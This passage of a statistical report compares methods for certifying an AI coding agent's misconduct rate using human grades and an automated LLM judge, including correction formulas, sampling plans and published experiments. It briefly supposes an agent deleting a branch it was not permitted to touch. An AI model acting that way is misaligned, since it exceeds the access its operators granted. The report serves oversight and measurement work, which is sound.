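Suppose, in the example, that people grade 2,000 transcripts and the sample matches the records perfectly, with five failures, four of them flagged, and 36 false alarms among the 1,995 acceptable transcripts. The estimates of s and f are then exactly right. Even so, the agent fails the test, because the flag rate on the other 18,000 transcripts is 2.00%, just above the cut-off of 1.99%. The human grades alone would easily have certified the agent, since five failures in 2,000 give an exact upper bound of 0.53%. The results differ because the test uses the human grades only to measure the judge, not to estimate the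 agent's failure rate directly.

Feng and colleagues work out when their test has more power than human grades alone. For large samples, the condition is

(s − f)² > [ t²·s(1 − s)/r + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − r) ] / [ r(1 − r) ]

In the example, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is about 9.5. The left side cannot exceed 1, so this judge is far from good enough. At the same threshold and failure rate, a judge with no false alarms would need a sensitivity above 94%, and a judge that caught every failure would need a false positive rate below about 0.25%. The same judge would meet the condition if the system failed 20% of the time and the threshold were 25%, because the right side would then be 0.39.

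### Experiments with the test

Feng and colleagues first simulated grades with 100 human-graded and 10,000 judge-scored items, a threshold of 25% and an allowed error of 5%, repeating each test 1,000 times. All the methods kept the rate of false certificates at or below 5%. The new test had more power than human grades alone when the judge had high sensitivity and a low false positive rate. In a further simulation with sensitivity of 0.95, that advantage disappeared when the false positive rate reached 0.5. Prediction-powered methods usually had more power than the new test, but none matched the oracle.

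The next experiments used three public datasets. On Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, which contain toxic comments and tweets, the systems under test were two small language models that classified the texts, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. On SafeRLHF, the system was the language model Alpaca-7B, and an unsafe answer counted as a failure. Larger language models served as the judges. The results were similar to those of the simulation. The rate of false certificates stayed near the 5% target, the test beat human grading when the judge was reliable, and prediction-powered methods usually had more power than the test, especially with poor judges.

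Individual samples could still mislead either approach. In one example from Hate Speech Offensive, the classifier was wrong 41% of the time, above the 30% threshold. In a sample of 25 human-graded tweets, the judge flagged all eight errors but also nine of the 17 correct classifications. The test therefore treated most of the judge's flags as false alarms and issued a false certificate, which the human grades alone did not support. In another sample of 25 tweets, people found only three errors, so the human grades alone supported a false certificate, but the test did not issue one.

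Feng and colleagues accept the lower power in order to learn what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps a developer choose or improve a judge. But their own experiments favour prediction-powered methods for deciding whether to certify the system.

### Does the test hold for small samples?

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of a false certificate is at most the allowed error plus a further term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀. This is weaker than their claim that the test limits false certificates at any finite sample size. The theorem gives no value for the constant in front of the further term, so an evaluator cannot calculate the risk for a given sample. The part for failures, 1/√n₁, is the hardest to shrink because n₁ is small whenever the failure rate is low.

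In the main simulation, an agent at the 25% threshold produces about 25 failures in 100 human-graded items, which is enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity. In the running example, 300 random grades contain on average 0.75 failures. 47% of such samples contain no failures, so the evaluator cannot estimate sensitivity. Another 35% contain exactly one, so the estimate is either 0 or 1. With either estimate, s(1 − s) is zero, so the term that should allow for uncertainty about sensitivity is also zero, even though the evaluator knows almost nothing about sensitivity.

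This can produce false certificates. For example, suppose an agent fails in exactly 1% of transcripts, and the judge raises no false alarms but catches only half of the failures, so it flags 0.5% of transcripts. In about 17% of samples of 300 transcripts, human graders find at least one failure and the judge has flagged every failure they find. The evaluator then estimates the judge's sensitivity as 1, which gives a cut-off of about 0.88%. The agent passes because its 0.5% flag rate is below the cut-off. The risk of a false certificate is therefore at least 17%, while the evaluator believes it is 5%.

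Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the graded sample is extremely small. They suggest that a future version could use exact Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. Until someone develops and checks that version, the test is better suited to failure-rate thresholds of tens of percent than to a threshold of 1%.

### Adding bounds on the judge's errors

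An evaluator may know something about a judge before grading starts, for example that it catches at least 80% of failures on similar tasks. Feng and colleagues added such assumptions to their test by moving any estimate of s or f that fell outside an assumed range to the nearest end of that range. This increased power, most of all with fewer than 50 human grades. They warn that if the true rates lie outside the assumed range, the test may produce too many false certificates.

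Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build bounds into a method called constrained maximum likelihood. It looks for the combination of r, s and f that makes all the observed grades most probable. Each graded transcript falls into one of four groups, and each ungraded transcript into one of two:

| Human grade | Judge's score | Probability |
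|---|---|---|
| Failure | Flagged | r·s |
| Failure | Not flagged | r·(1 − s) |
| Acceptable | Flagged | (1 − r)·f |
| Acceptable | Not flagged | (1 − r)·(1 − f) |
| None | Flagged | q = r·s + (1 − r)·f |
| None | Not flagged | 1 − q |

The method multiplies these probabilities over all transcripts and finds the values that maximize the product, keeping s and f within their bounds. Unlike the "Noisy but Valid" test, it also uses the human grades as direct evidence about the failure rate. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without bounds, this approach is as precise as *PPI++* in large samples. Modelling the judge's errors therefore improves precision in such samples only if the bounds add information.

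The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the graded sample. They start with a uniform prior for each rate, update it with the grades, and take the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. With few grades, the bounds are wide. If 300 graded transcripts contain no failures, they provide no information about sensitivity, so its bounds are the middle 75% of the prior, 0.125 to 0.875. If five of those transcripts are false alarms, the bounds for the false positive rate are about 1.1% and 2.9%. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a flag rate of 2% would then be compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 1.1%.

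Bounds that exclude the true value bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes s and f at single values. If those values are wrong, the bias remains even as the numbers of human-graded and judge-scored transcripts grow in a fixed ratio. The variance still shrinks to zero, so the estimate converges on the wrong failure rate. Overestimating either s or f makes the estimate too low, and the error in f dominates when failures are rare.

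Suppose an agent fails in exactly 1% of its runs, and the evaluator fixes the judge's false positive rate at 2.3% instead of the correct 1.8%. With 1,000 graded and 19,000 ungraded transcripts in typical proportions, the method would estimate a failure rate of about 0.56%, because it would treat some flags on real failures as false alarms. Bounds from the graded sample narrow as the sample grows, so they should not cause a lasting bias like this. But a 75% interval excludes the true value in roughly a quarter of evaluations.

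In experiments on Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with *PPI++* and similar methods. A second version grouped the transcripts by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when human grades were scarce.

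A lower mean squared error does not make the method safe for certification. Trading a little bias for less variance makes sense when the goal is a good estimate, but a downward bias near the threshold leads directly to false certificates. Shen and colleagues did not measure how often their method would produce false certificates. They also note that their theory does not cover bounds calculated from the same grades the method then uses to estimate the failure rate.

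### What each method requires and guarantees

The table includes the exact bound from human grades alone as a reference. All the methods treat human grades as correct.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Protection against false certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone, exact binomial bound | A random graded sample | Independent transcripts | Holds at every sample size |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random graded sample and judge scores for all transcripts | A judge fixed without using the graded sample | Holds in large samples; a version for any sample size can need far more grades |
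| *PPI++* | The same | The same, with enough graded failures to estimate the weight | Holds in large samples; the normal formula passes any clean sample |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | The judge's flag rate, sensitivity and false positive rate | The same judge error rates on the transcripts being certified | None without a separate calculation of uncertainty |
| "Noisy but Valid" test | A random graded sample containing failures, and a large judge-scored set | The same judge error rates in both sets | Approaches the stated level as graded failures and other transcripts accumulate |
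| Constrained maximum likelihood | A random graded sample, judge scores and bounds on the judge's error rates | True error rates within the bounds | None proven; wrong fixed values cause a lasting bias |

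## How many human grades the ungraded transcripts can save

Correcting for a judge's errors is worthwhile only if it lets the evaluator reach the same precision with fewer human grades. The saving depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human grades. When failures are rare, even a good judge's scores correlate only weakly with the human grades.

### The saving from a given correlation

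The tuned estimate in *PPI++* corrects the human average with the judge's scores, to which it gives a weight λ. If the judge has scored so many transcripts that its overall average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_H² − 2λC + λ²σ_J²) / n

where n is the number of human grades, σ_H² the variance of those grades, σ_J² the variance of the judge's scores and C the covariance between the two. The variance is smallest at λ = C / σ_J², where it becomes

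σ_H²(1 − ρ²) / n, with ρ = C / (σ_H σ_J)

Here ρ is the correlation between judge and human grades, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Human grades alone would give a variance of σ_H² / n, so an evaluator who also uses the judge's grades needs only n*(1 − ρ²) human grades to match the precision of n* human grades alone.

The share of human grades saved is the square of the correlation, so a moderate correlation saves little. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the grades, and one of 0.9 saves 81%. The evaluator needs a correlation of about 0.71 to save half.

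Scoring more transcripts with the judge can't reduce the number of human grades needed below n*(1 − ρ²), and neither can a cleverer unbiased formula. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method has a lower variance than the tuned estimate when the human and judge grades are both yes or no and people grade a random sample. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. An evaluator can do better only by accepting some bias, adding outside knowledge about the judge or choosing the transcripts differently.

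### Why rare failures leave little to save

For yes-or-no grades, the squared correlation follows from the failure rate r, the judge's sensitivity s, its false positive rate f and its flag rate q:

ρ² = r(1 − r)(s − f)² / (q(1 − q))

Every row of the table uses the same judge as the example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 1.8%. Only the agent's failure rate varies. The last column assumes unlimited judge scores.

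| True failure rate | Share of flags that are real failures | ρ² | Human-only grades that 1,000 grades plus the judge are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 0.68 | 3,130 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.63 | 2,720 |
| 2% | 48% | 0.37 | 1,580 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.24 | 1,320 |
| 0.25% | 10% | 0.08 | 1,080 |

The same judge roughly triples the effective sample size at a failure rate of 30% and adds 8% to it at the example's 0.25%.

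At a 30% failure rate, 20,000 transcripts contain 6,000 failures. The judge catches 4,800 of them and raises about 250 false alarms, so almost all the transcripts it flags are failures. At 0.25%, it catches 40 failures and raises 360 false alarms, more than before because there are more acceptable transcripts to flag by mistake. At this lower rate, if the judge flags an unusually high share of the graded sample, the likely reason is a few extra false alarms, which give no information about the failure rate.

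When failures are rare, ρ² is close to the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are real failures. In the example this is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. A developer who wants a more useful judge should therefore work on false alarms first. If the judge caught all 50 failures and still raised 360 false alarms, ρ² would rise only to 0.12. If it still caught 40 but raised just 24 false alarms, ρ² would be about 0.5.

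How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how many human grades it saves. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, a judge can produce exactly the right average and still save no human grades. In the example, a judge that flagged 50 transcripts at random would produce the correct rate of 0.25% and agree with people on 99.5% of transcripts, compared with 98% for the example's own judge, but its scores would be unrelated to the human grades.

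They find that a balanced measure, which averages the judge's accuracy on failures and on acceptable transcripts, does guarantee some saving. In this report's notation, ρ² is at least 4r(1 − r)(s − f)². But the guarantee also shrinks as the failure rate falls. For the example's judge, this lower bound is 0.51 at a failure rate of 30% and 0.006 at 0.25%.

Without tuning, a judge can make the estimate worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the untuned method in terms of the failure rate and the judge's error rates. With many judge scores it is approximately

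(e − (q − r)²) / n

where e is the share of transcripts that the judge gets wrong. At a failure rate of 30%, 1,000 human grades with the untuned correction are worth about 2,980 without it. At 2% they are worth 910, and at 0.25% only about 140. For rare failures the untuned method saves grades only if the judge makes fewer errors than the agent has failures.

### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner and colleagues asked how much a judge can help developers evaluate a new model that is better than the judge. They assume that people grade a random sample, that the judge scores those items and many more, and that every grade is yes or no. Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% and no higher than the model's success rate. A judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates therefore can't cut the required human grades by more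 than half, however many items it scores.

To prove this, they fix the agreement rate and the model's success rate. The only thing left to vary is how the judge's errors divide between missed failures and false alarms, which depends on its sensitivity. They show that ρ² is highest at one end of the range:

- If the judge misses every failure, ρ² is at most 1/9.
- If the judge catches every failure, all its errors are false alarms. The highest values of ρ² then occur when it makes as many errors as the model has failures, and they approach 1/2 as both become rare.

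On the coding agent's transcripts, a judge that caught all 50 failures but raised 50 false alarms would make as many errors as there are failures. Its ρ² would be 0.499, just under the limit.

In experiments, the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The best possible gain in effective sample size stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers in place of human experts, and the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the gain was below two even when the strongest judge graded the weakest model.

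They also let the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no. This helped, but when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5, it still reduced the number of human grades needed by less than a factor of two. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects helped only occasionally. When Claude judged GPT-4, the reduction exceeded a factor of two in six subjects. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

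### Applying the theorem to misconduct

The theorem concerns tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A judge must be able to do the chemistry to mark a chemistry question reliably. But it may need less skill than the agent to recognise misconduct. For example, a fairly weak model can detect that an agent deleted a branch it wasn't allowed to touch, if it is given the log and a list of permissions. Dorner and colleagues accept that saving more than half of the human grades is possible when evaluation is much easier than the task.

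Only the number of errors matters for the mathematics, though. The judge's errors are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, and the agent's failures are the ones the judge misses plus the ones it catches. The judge therefore makes fewer errors than the agent has failures only if it catches more failures than it raises false alarms, which means that more than half of its flags must be correct.

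The judge in the example makes 370 errors, while the agent has 50 failures, and one flag in ten is correct, so the limit applies. When an agent rarely misbehaves, its judge has to be very accurate, because 20,000 transcripts give it 20,000 chances to make an error. If the agent improved to five failures, the judge could make at most four errors without the limit applying. Being able to recognise real misconduct easily raises the judge's sensitivity, but the judge must also avoid flagging thousands of unusual but authorised actions.

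A sufficiently accurate judge can exceed the limit. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to show that the gain is at most 2/ε for a judge that makes at least ε times as many errors as the model has failures, where ε is at most 1. If the judge in the example caught 40 of the 50 failures and raised no false alarms, it would make ten errors, so ε would be 0.2. The effective sample size could then grow at most tenfold, and the formula for ρ² gives an actual gain of about fivefold.

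The theorem assumes that people grade a random sample, so it doesn't limit how many human grades an evaluator can save by using the judge's flags to choose which transcripts people read.

### Planning the number of grades

An evaluator with a limited number of judge scores needs a formula that accounts for that number. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives one from a statistical method for missing data. The judge scores all N transcripts, and people grade each with a known probability π. The method predicts a human grade for every transcript from the judge's score, then uses the graded transcripts to correct the predictions. Statisticians call it doubly robust because the result is valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are correct. Here the evaluator sets the probabilities, so the result is still valid when the judge is poor, though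 less precise.

To match the precision of n* human grades, Kim's plan must satisfy approximately

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π)/π]

The 1 in the brackets is the variance the evaluator would have if people graded all N transcripts. The rest is the penalty for predicting most of the grades. Replacing π with n/N and solving for the number of human grades gives

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Suppose the target is the precision of 200 human grades, and earlier data suggest a ρ² of 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human grades are enough. An unlimited number of judge scores would reduce this only to 60. Extra judge scores help very little when the judge is poor. If ρ² is 0.1 and the target is the precision of 100 human grades, doubling the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human grades needed from 95 to 92.

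Estimating the coding agent's failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes 9,600 human grades. Using all 20,000 judge scores as well would reduce that only to about 9,200.

Kim also considers judges that are more reliable on some kinds of transcript than on others. She cites a study of empathic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Her worked case has two groups of 500 items, with ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the target is again the precision of 200 human grades. The plan with the fewest human grades uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. A plan that uses 150 and 45 also meets the target but needs more than twice as many grades, because it puts most of them where the judge is already reliable.

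The plan that needs the fewest grades samples each group at a rate proportional to √(1 − ρ²). This saves little compared with grading both groups at the same rate, which would take about 101 grades. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Her formula gives both groups the same variance, so it doesn't suit a division into flagged and unflagged transcripts. In the example, one flagged transcript in ten is a failure, compared with one unflagged transcript in 1,960.

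Kim's formula needs a value of ρ² before grading starts, which usually comes from a pilot study. If the evaluator assumed 0.7 and the true value were 0.4, the 65 human grades would be worth about 106 instead of 200. A pilot of 300 transcripts from the coding agent would contain at most one failure about 83% of the time, far too few to estimate a correlation.

### Simulated savings and the minimum sample

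Arawjo's formula for the effective sample size is Kim's formula rearranged. He tested how much judges help in practice by simulating experiments with *evalstats*, his software for analysing AI evaluations. With 1,000 judge-scored items and a ρ² of 0.4, the human grades were worth 1.57 times as many on average, and the lowest estimate was 1.36 times. At a ρ² of 0.6, they were worth about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, the least favourable setting gave only 1.06 times, so Arawjo considers such a judge too poor to use and recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4.

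Under these limits, the example's judge is too poor to use if the agent fails in less than about 0.8% of runs, and worthwhile if the agent fails in more than about 2.4%. A developer could validate this judge on an early version of an agent that misbehaves often and find it very helpful, but get almost nothing from it once the agent has improved enough to deserve a certificate.

A judge with a ρ² above 0.4 may still not be worth the effort. With 30 human grades and 300 judge scores, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of about 17 human grades. Arawjo therefore advises evaluators to weigh the gain against the work of building and checking a judge.

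In the simulations, skipping the correction also raised the risk of a false finding. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only when they were above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, a strongly biased judge still produced false findings about 37% of the time with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect.

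Arawjo's demonstration with real judges used 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. The average score from six judges showed a significant difference (p = 0.0002), although the judges' agreement with people was 0.66. Arawjo then corrected the scores with 30 human grades per topic and repeated the analysis 300 times, using a different random set of human grades each time. The main test reported a difference in 5% of the repetitions, which is the rate expected when there is no difference.

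Arawjo set the minimum at 15 human grades partly because, in his simulations, limiting false findings without losing too much power was hardest at that size. He advises 30 for each condition that researchers compare. Even 30 is far too few to certify behaviour when failures are rare, because 30 random transcripts from the coding agent would contain no failure about 93% of the time.

In a sample that small, the judge and the human graders may agree on every transcript, and the correction would then treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the graded sample, one false alarm and one missed failure. This keeps the estimated uncertainty above zero, but the result then depends on an arbitrary choice instead of evidence about the judge. It also lacks the guarantee of an exact bound.

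### Clean samples and an unknown judge

A gain in precision doesn't translate directly into a smaller zero-failure sample. The sample must be large enough that an agent whose failure rate is at the threshold would rarely pass, and the evaluator has to consider every way such an agent could have produced the same judge scores.

Suppose the evaluator knows nothing about the judge's accuracy. The agent in the example has 50 failures, and the judge flags 40 of them along with 360 acceptable transcripts. Another agent has 200 failures, which puts it at the 1% threshold, and its judge misses all of them while flagging 400 acceptable transcripts. Both agents have 400 flagged and 19,600 unflagged transcripts, so the judge's scores alone can't distinguish them.

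To rule out the second agent, people must grade unflagged transcripts. Its 200 failures make up 1.02% of them, so the evaluator needs the smallest n for which

(1 − 200/19,600)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Certification takes 293 human grades with the judge, compared with 299 without it. If the certificate covers only the 20,000 records, the exact calculation gives 290 instead of 296. In both cases, the 20,000 judge scores save at most six human grades, because any real failures among the flagged transcripts leave less of the 1% for failures among the rest.

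The judge is right about 97% of the second agent's transcripts, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule out that case. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 99% agreement can understate the failure rate by one percentage point, which is the entire threshold in this example.

If the evaluator assumes that the judge catches at least 80% of failures, nobody has to grade an unflagged transcript. Suppose people check the 400 flagged transcripts and confirm 40 failures. Those 40 are at least 80% of the total, so the 20,000 records contain at most about 50 failures, or 0.25%. Allowing for chance in which failures the judge catches raises the limit to 57, or 0.29%, which is still far below the threshold.

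This certificate would also hold under a much weaker assumption, since with 40 confirmed failures, a sensitivity of about 0.25 is enough to rule out 200 or more failures at 95% confidence. But if the judge caught only one failure in ten, the same 40 would imply about 400 failures, a rate of 2%. Checking the flagged transcripts would not reveal the problem, because the missed failures are all among the unflagged ones.

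The assumption therefore replaces evidence that human grades would otherwise have provided. Other methods also substitute assumptions for grades, including the oracle version of the test by Feng and colleagues, and the method of Shen and colleagues when its bounds come from outside knowledge.

Earlier studies of the judge can support the assumed sensitivity if the judge makes similar errors on this agent. Measuring sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes about 100 verified failures, twice as many as this agent has. Checking the assumption directly on the 20,000 records would require showing that the judge missed no more than ten failures among the 19,600 unflagged transcripts. Graders would have to read about 4,700 of those transcripts without finding a failure, nearly 16 times as many transcripts as the original certificate requires.

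## Choosing which transcripts humans grade

The judge only slightly reduces the number of human grades the coding agent's evaluator needs, partly because people grade a random sample, in which only one transcript in 50 is flagged. The evaluator can also use the flags to choose which transcripts people grade. The estimate remains valid if every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the analysis corrects for differences in those chances.

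### Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. With 1,000 grades and the judge's flags as strata, it works as follows:

1. The evaluator separates the 400 flagged transcripts from the 19,600 unflagged ones.
2. People grade 213 randomly drawn flagged transcripts and 787 randomly drawn unflagged ones, without seeing the flags.
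3. The evaluator divides each grade by the transcript's chance of selection. A flagged transcript had a 53% chance, so each graded one counts as 1.9 transcripts. An unflagged one had a 4% chance and counts as 24.9.
4. The weighted number of failures, divided by 20,000, is the estimated failure rate.

Statisticians call the third step inverse-probability weighting. A typical sample contains 21 failures among the flagged transcripts and none among the unflagged ones, which gives an estimate of about 39 failures, or 0.20%. A single failure among the unflagged transcripts in the sample would raise the estimate to 0.32%. Over many samples, the estimates average 0.25%, which is the true rate.

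An evaluator who forgot the weights would report 21 failures in 1,000 transcripts, or 2.1%, and refuse the certificate. Weighting also made a large difference in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), which used a panel of language models in place of human graders. The panel checked 500 translated items from each of six risk groups and marked 6.9% of them as major errors. Weighting each group by its true size reduced the estimate to 2.9%. Mohl and colleagues reweighted their results for the same reason.

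### The best split

If stratum h contains a share W_h of all transcripts, its grades have a standard deviation S_h and people grade n_h of its transcripts, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

One extra grade in a stratum reduces that stratum's term in the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². Moving a grade to a stratum where this reduction is larger lowers the total variance. At the best split, the reduction is the same in every stratum, which means that n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives more grades to strata that are large or whose grades vary a lot. The variance is then (Σ W_h S_h)² / n, where n is the total number of grades.

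| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts | 2% | 98% |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0.051% |
| Standard deviation of grades | 0.300 | 0.0226 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.0060 | 0.0221 |
| Best share of grades | 21% | 79% |

The variance is (0.0060 + 0.0221)² / n, or 0.00079 / n, which is lower than the random-sample variance of 0.00249 / n by a factor of about 3.15. Correcting a random sample with the judge's scores reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.08.

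Almost all of this gain comes from grading flagged transcripts at a higher rate. If the evaluator gave them only their natural 2% of the grades, stratification would be worth exactly as much as the judge correction:

| Share of grades on flagged transcripts | Random grades that 100 such grades are worth |
|---|---|
| 2% | 108 |
| 10% | 276 |
| 21% | 315 |
| 50% | 237 |
| 90% | 51 |

The evaluator doesn't need to know the standard deviations precisely, because giving flagged transcripts anywhere from 10% to 50% of the grading at least doubles the value of a grade. But giving them nearly all of it is worse than ignoring the flags. The best split saves far more grading than Kim's unequal sampling did, because the standard deviation here is 13 times larger among flagged transcripts than among unflagged ones.

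To estimate the failure rate of the 20,000 records to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to grade all 400 flagged transcripts and about 1,700 unflagged ones, for a total of about 2,100 instead of 6,500. The usual normal interval is still unsafe, because in 40% of such samples the unflagged transcripts contain no failures and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. An exact binomial bound on the failure rate among unflagged transcripts avoids this. With 40 failures among the flagged transcripts and none among the 1,700 unflagged ones, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.37%.

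### Why a zero-failure certificate gets no shorter

Certification has to guard against an agent with 200 failures that the judge missed entirely, and humans can find those failures only by grading unflagged transcripts. If the evaluator divided the 299 grades of the zero-failure rule in the way that is best for precision, 64 would go to flagged transcripts and 235 to unflagged ones. The agent with 200 missed failures would then pass 9% of the time instead of 5%. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 372 grades, split in the same proportions.

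The zero-failure rule would also reject the coding agent almost every time, because a tenth of its flagged transcripts are failures. A sample of 64 flagged transcripts would contain no failures about once in a thousand attempts. A fairer rule would count the failures among the flagged transcripts and put an upper bound on the number among the unflagged ones. Suppose people grade all 400 flagged transcripts and confirm 40 failures. To certify the 20,000 records, the evaluator must still rule out 160 or more failures among the unflagged transcripts, which requires grading 366 of them and finding no failures. This plan takes 766 grades and has a power of 83%. The plan with 773 randomly drawn transcripts and three failures allowed has a power of 87%, so the flags save no meaningful amount of grading.

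The formula for precision can hide this. By that formula, 38 grades, 30 of them on unflagged transcripts, seem to be enough to show that a rate of 0.25% is below 1%. But 30 unflagged transcripts from the agent with 200 missed failures would include no failures 73% of the time.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict in general terms. Neyman allocation minimises the variance, but sampling each stratum in proportion to its size minimises the worst-case error bound from Hoeffding's inequality. In the example, Neyman allocation requires 22% more grades than proportional sampling to reach the same Hoeffding guarantee.

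### Setting a separate chance for each transcript

Many judges report a probability of failure instead of a yes or no, so the evaluator can give each transcript its own chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced this method, which lets people concentrate on the cases where a model is unsure. Their estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [ f_i + (Y_i − f_i) × ξ_i / π_i ]

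where N is the number of transcripts, f_i the judge's score for transcript i, Y_i the human grade, π_i the chance of selection, and ξ_i is 1 if people graded the transcript and 0 if they didn't. An ungraded transcript contributes the judge's score. A graded one also contributes the judge's error, scaled up to represent similar transcripts that nobody graded. If every transcript has the same chance, the formula reduces to prediction-powered inference.

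Zrnic and Candès show that the variance is lowest when the chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error, √E[(Y − f)²]. Nobody knows these errors in advance, so the evaluator has to use the judge's own uncertainty. For yes-or-no grades, Zrnic and Candès measure this uncertainty as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the judge's probability of failure. In the best case among their experiments on opinion polls, census data and proteins, active selection saved over 80% of the sample that classical methods needed.

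That uncertainty measure works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose the judge's probabilities for the coding agent were exactly right, at 10% for flagged transcripts and 0.051% for unflagged ones. The measure would put 80% of the grades on flagged transcripts, and the variance would be about the same as with random sampling. This is because the measure rises in proportion to the probability of failure, while the best chance of selection for rare failures rises only with the square root of that probability. Zrnic and Candès also recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling, to protect against wrong uncertainty scores. An equal mixture would put 41% of the grades on flagged transcripts and make each grade as informative as about 2.7 grades from random sampling.

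Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine strata with the judge correction in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They divide the items by judge score, usually into ten strata, and apply *PPI++* with a separate weight on the judge scores in each. The best number of human grades for a stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between human grades and weighted judge scores. They estimate that standard deviation from the judge's confidence. On Seahorse, a dataset of summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as 600 without the judge.

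If the judge outputs only yes or no and its flags define the strata, every transcript in a stratum has the same score. The correction then has no further effect, and the method is the same as ordinary stratified sampling. The method's confidence level also holds only for large samples, and Fisch and colleagues recommend other methods when small-sample guarantees are important.

### Savings in recent language-model evaluations

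The most detailed comparison is by Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took four datasets that people had already graded in full, revealed a quarter of the grades to each method and measured how far its estimate was from the result from all the grades. Three datasets recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, recorded whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems.

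Dividing the items into ten strata by judge score and sampling from each in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error. Without the strata, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference tasks and more than twice as high for over half of the AttributedQA systems. Adding the best possible linear judge correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the strata already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

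Unequal allocation based on the judge's confidence was less dependable. It reduced error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but its effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. A version of active selection designed to resist bad uncertainty scores beat uniform sampling with the same pilot and estimator for 18 systems, but it beat proportional strata for only four. It also used more grades than planned in about 48% of runs, because it controls the number of grades only on average.

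Choi and colleagues grouped answers into strata by the model's confidence in them. They tested this on GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points with proportional sampling and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. A plain random sample would give about 2.8. Checking the same number of answers in every stratum gave 4.56, because most answers fell into a few large strata that received too few checks.

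They also calculated whether using a second model as a judge, with known error rates, could reduce the number of human labels needed. Even under ideal conditions, only six of 56 pairings of model and judge did so on MMLU-Pro, and none did on a test that included images.

Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, chooses each new item using the answers collected so far. Across eight datasets, this was more efficient than an earlier sequential method in the vast majority of settings. Results against uniform sampling were mixed, and in some cases the extra adaptivity reduced efficiency.

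Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and a simple weighted average of the human grades. This suits the tasks they studied, where both outcomes are common. For the coding agent, however, 100 grades collected this way would be only as informative as 108 collected without it, and nearly all the available gain would come from the unequal allocation that they found unreliable. An evaluator measuring rare failures should therefore grade flagged transcripts at a higher rate than unflagged ones, but still use well over half of the grades on unflagged ones.

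### How selection goes wrong

Grading only the flagged transcripts leaves out every failure that the judge missed. Weighting can't correct for this, because the unflagged transcripts had no chance of being selected. The judge then appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, which is a sign of this problem in the results.

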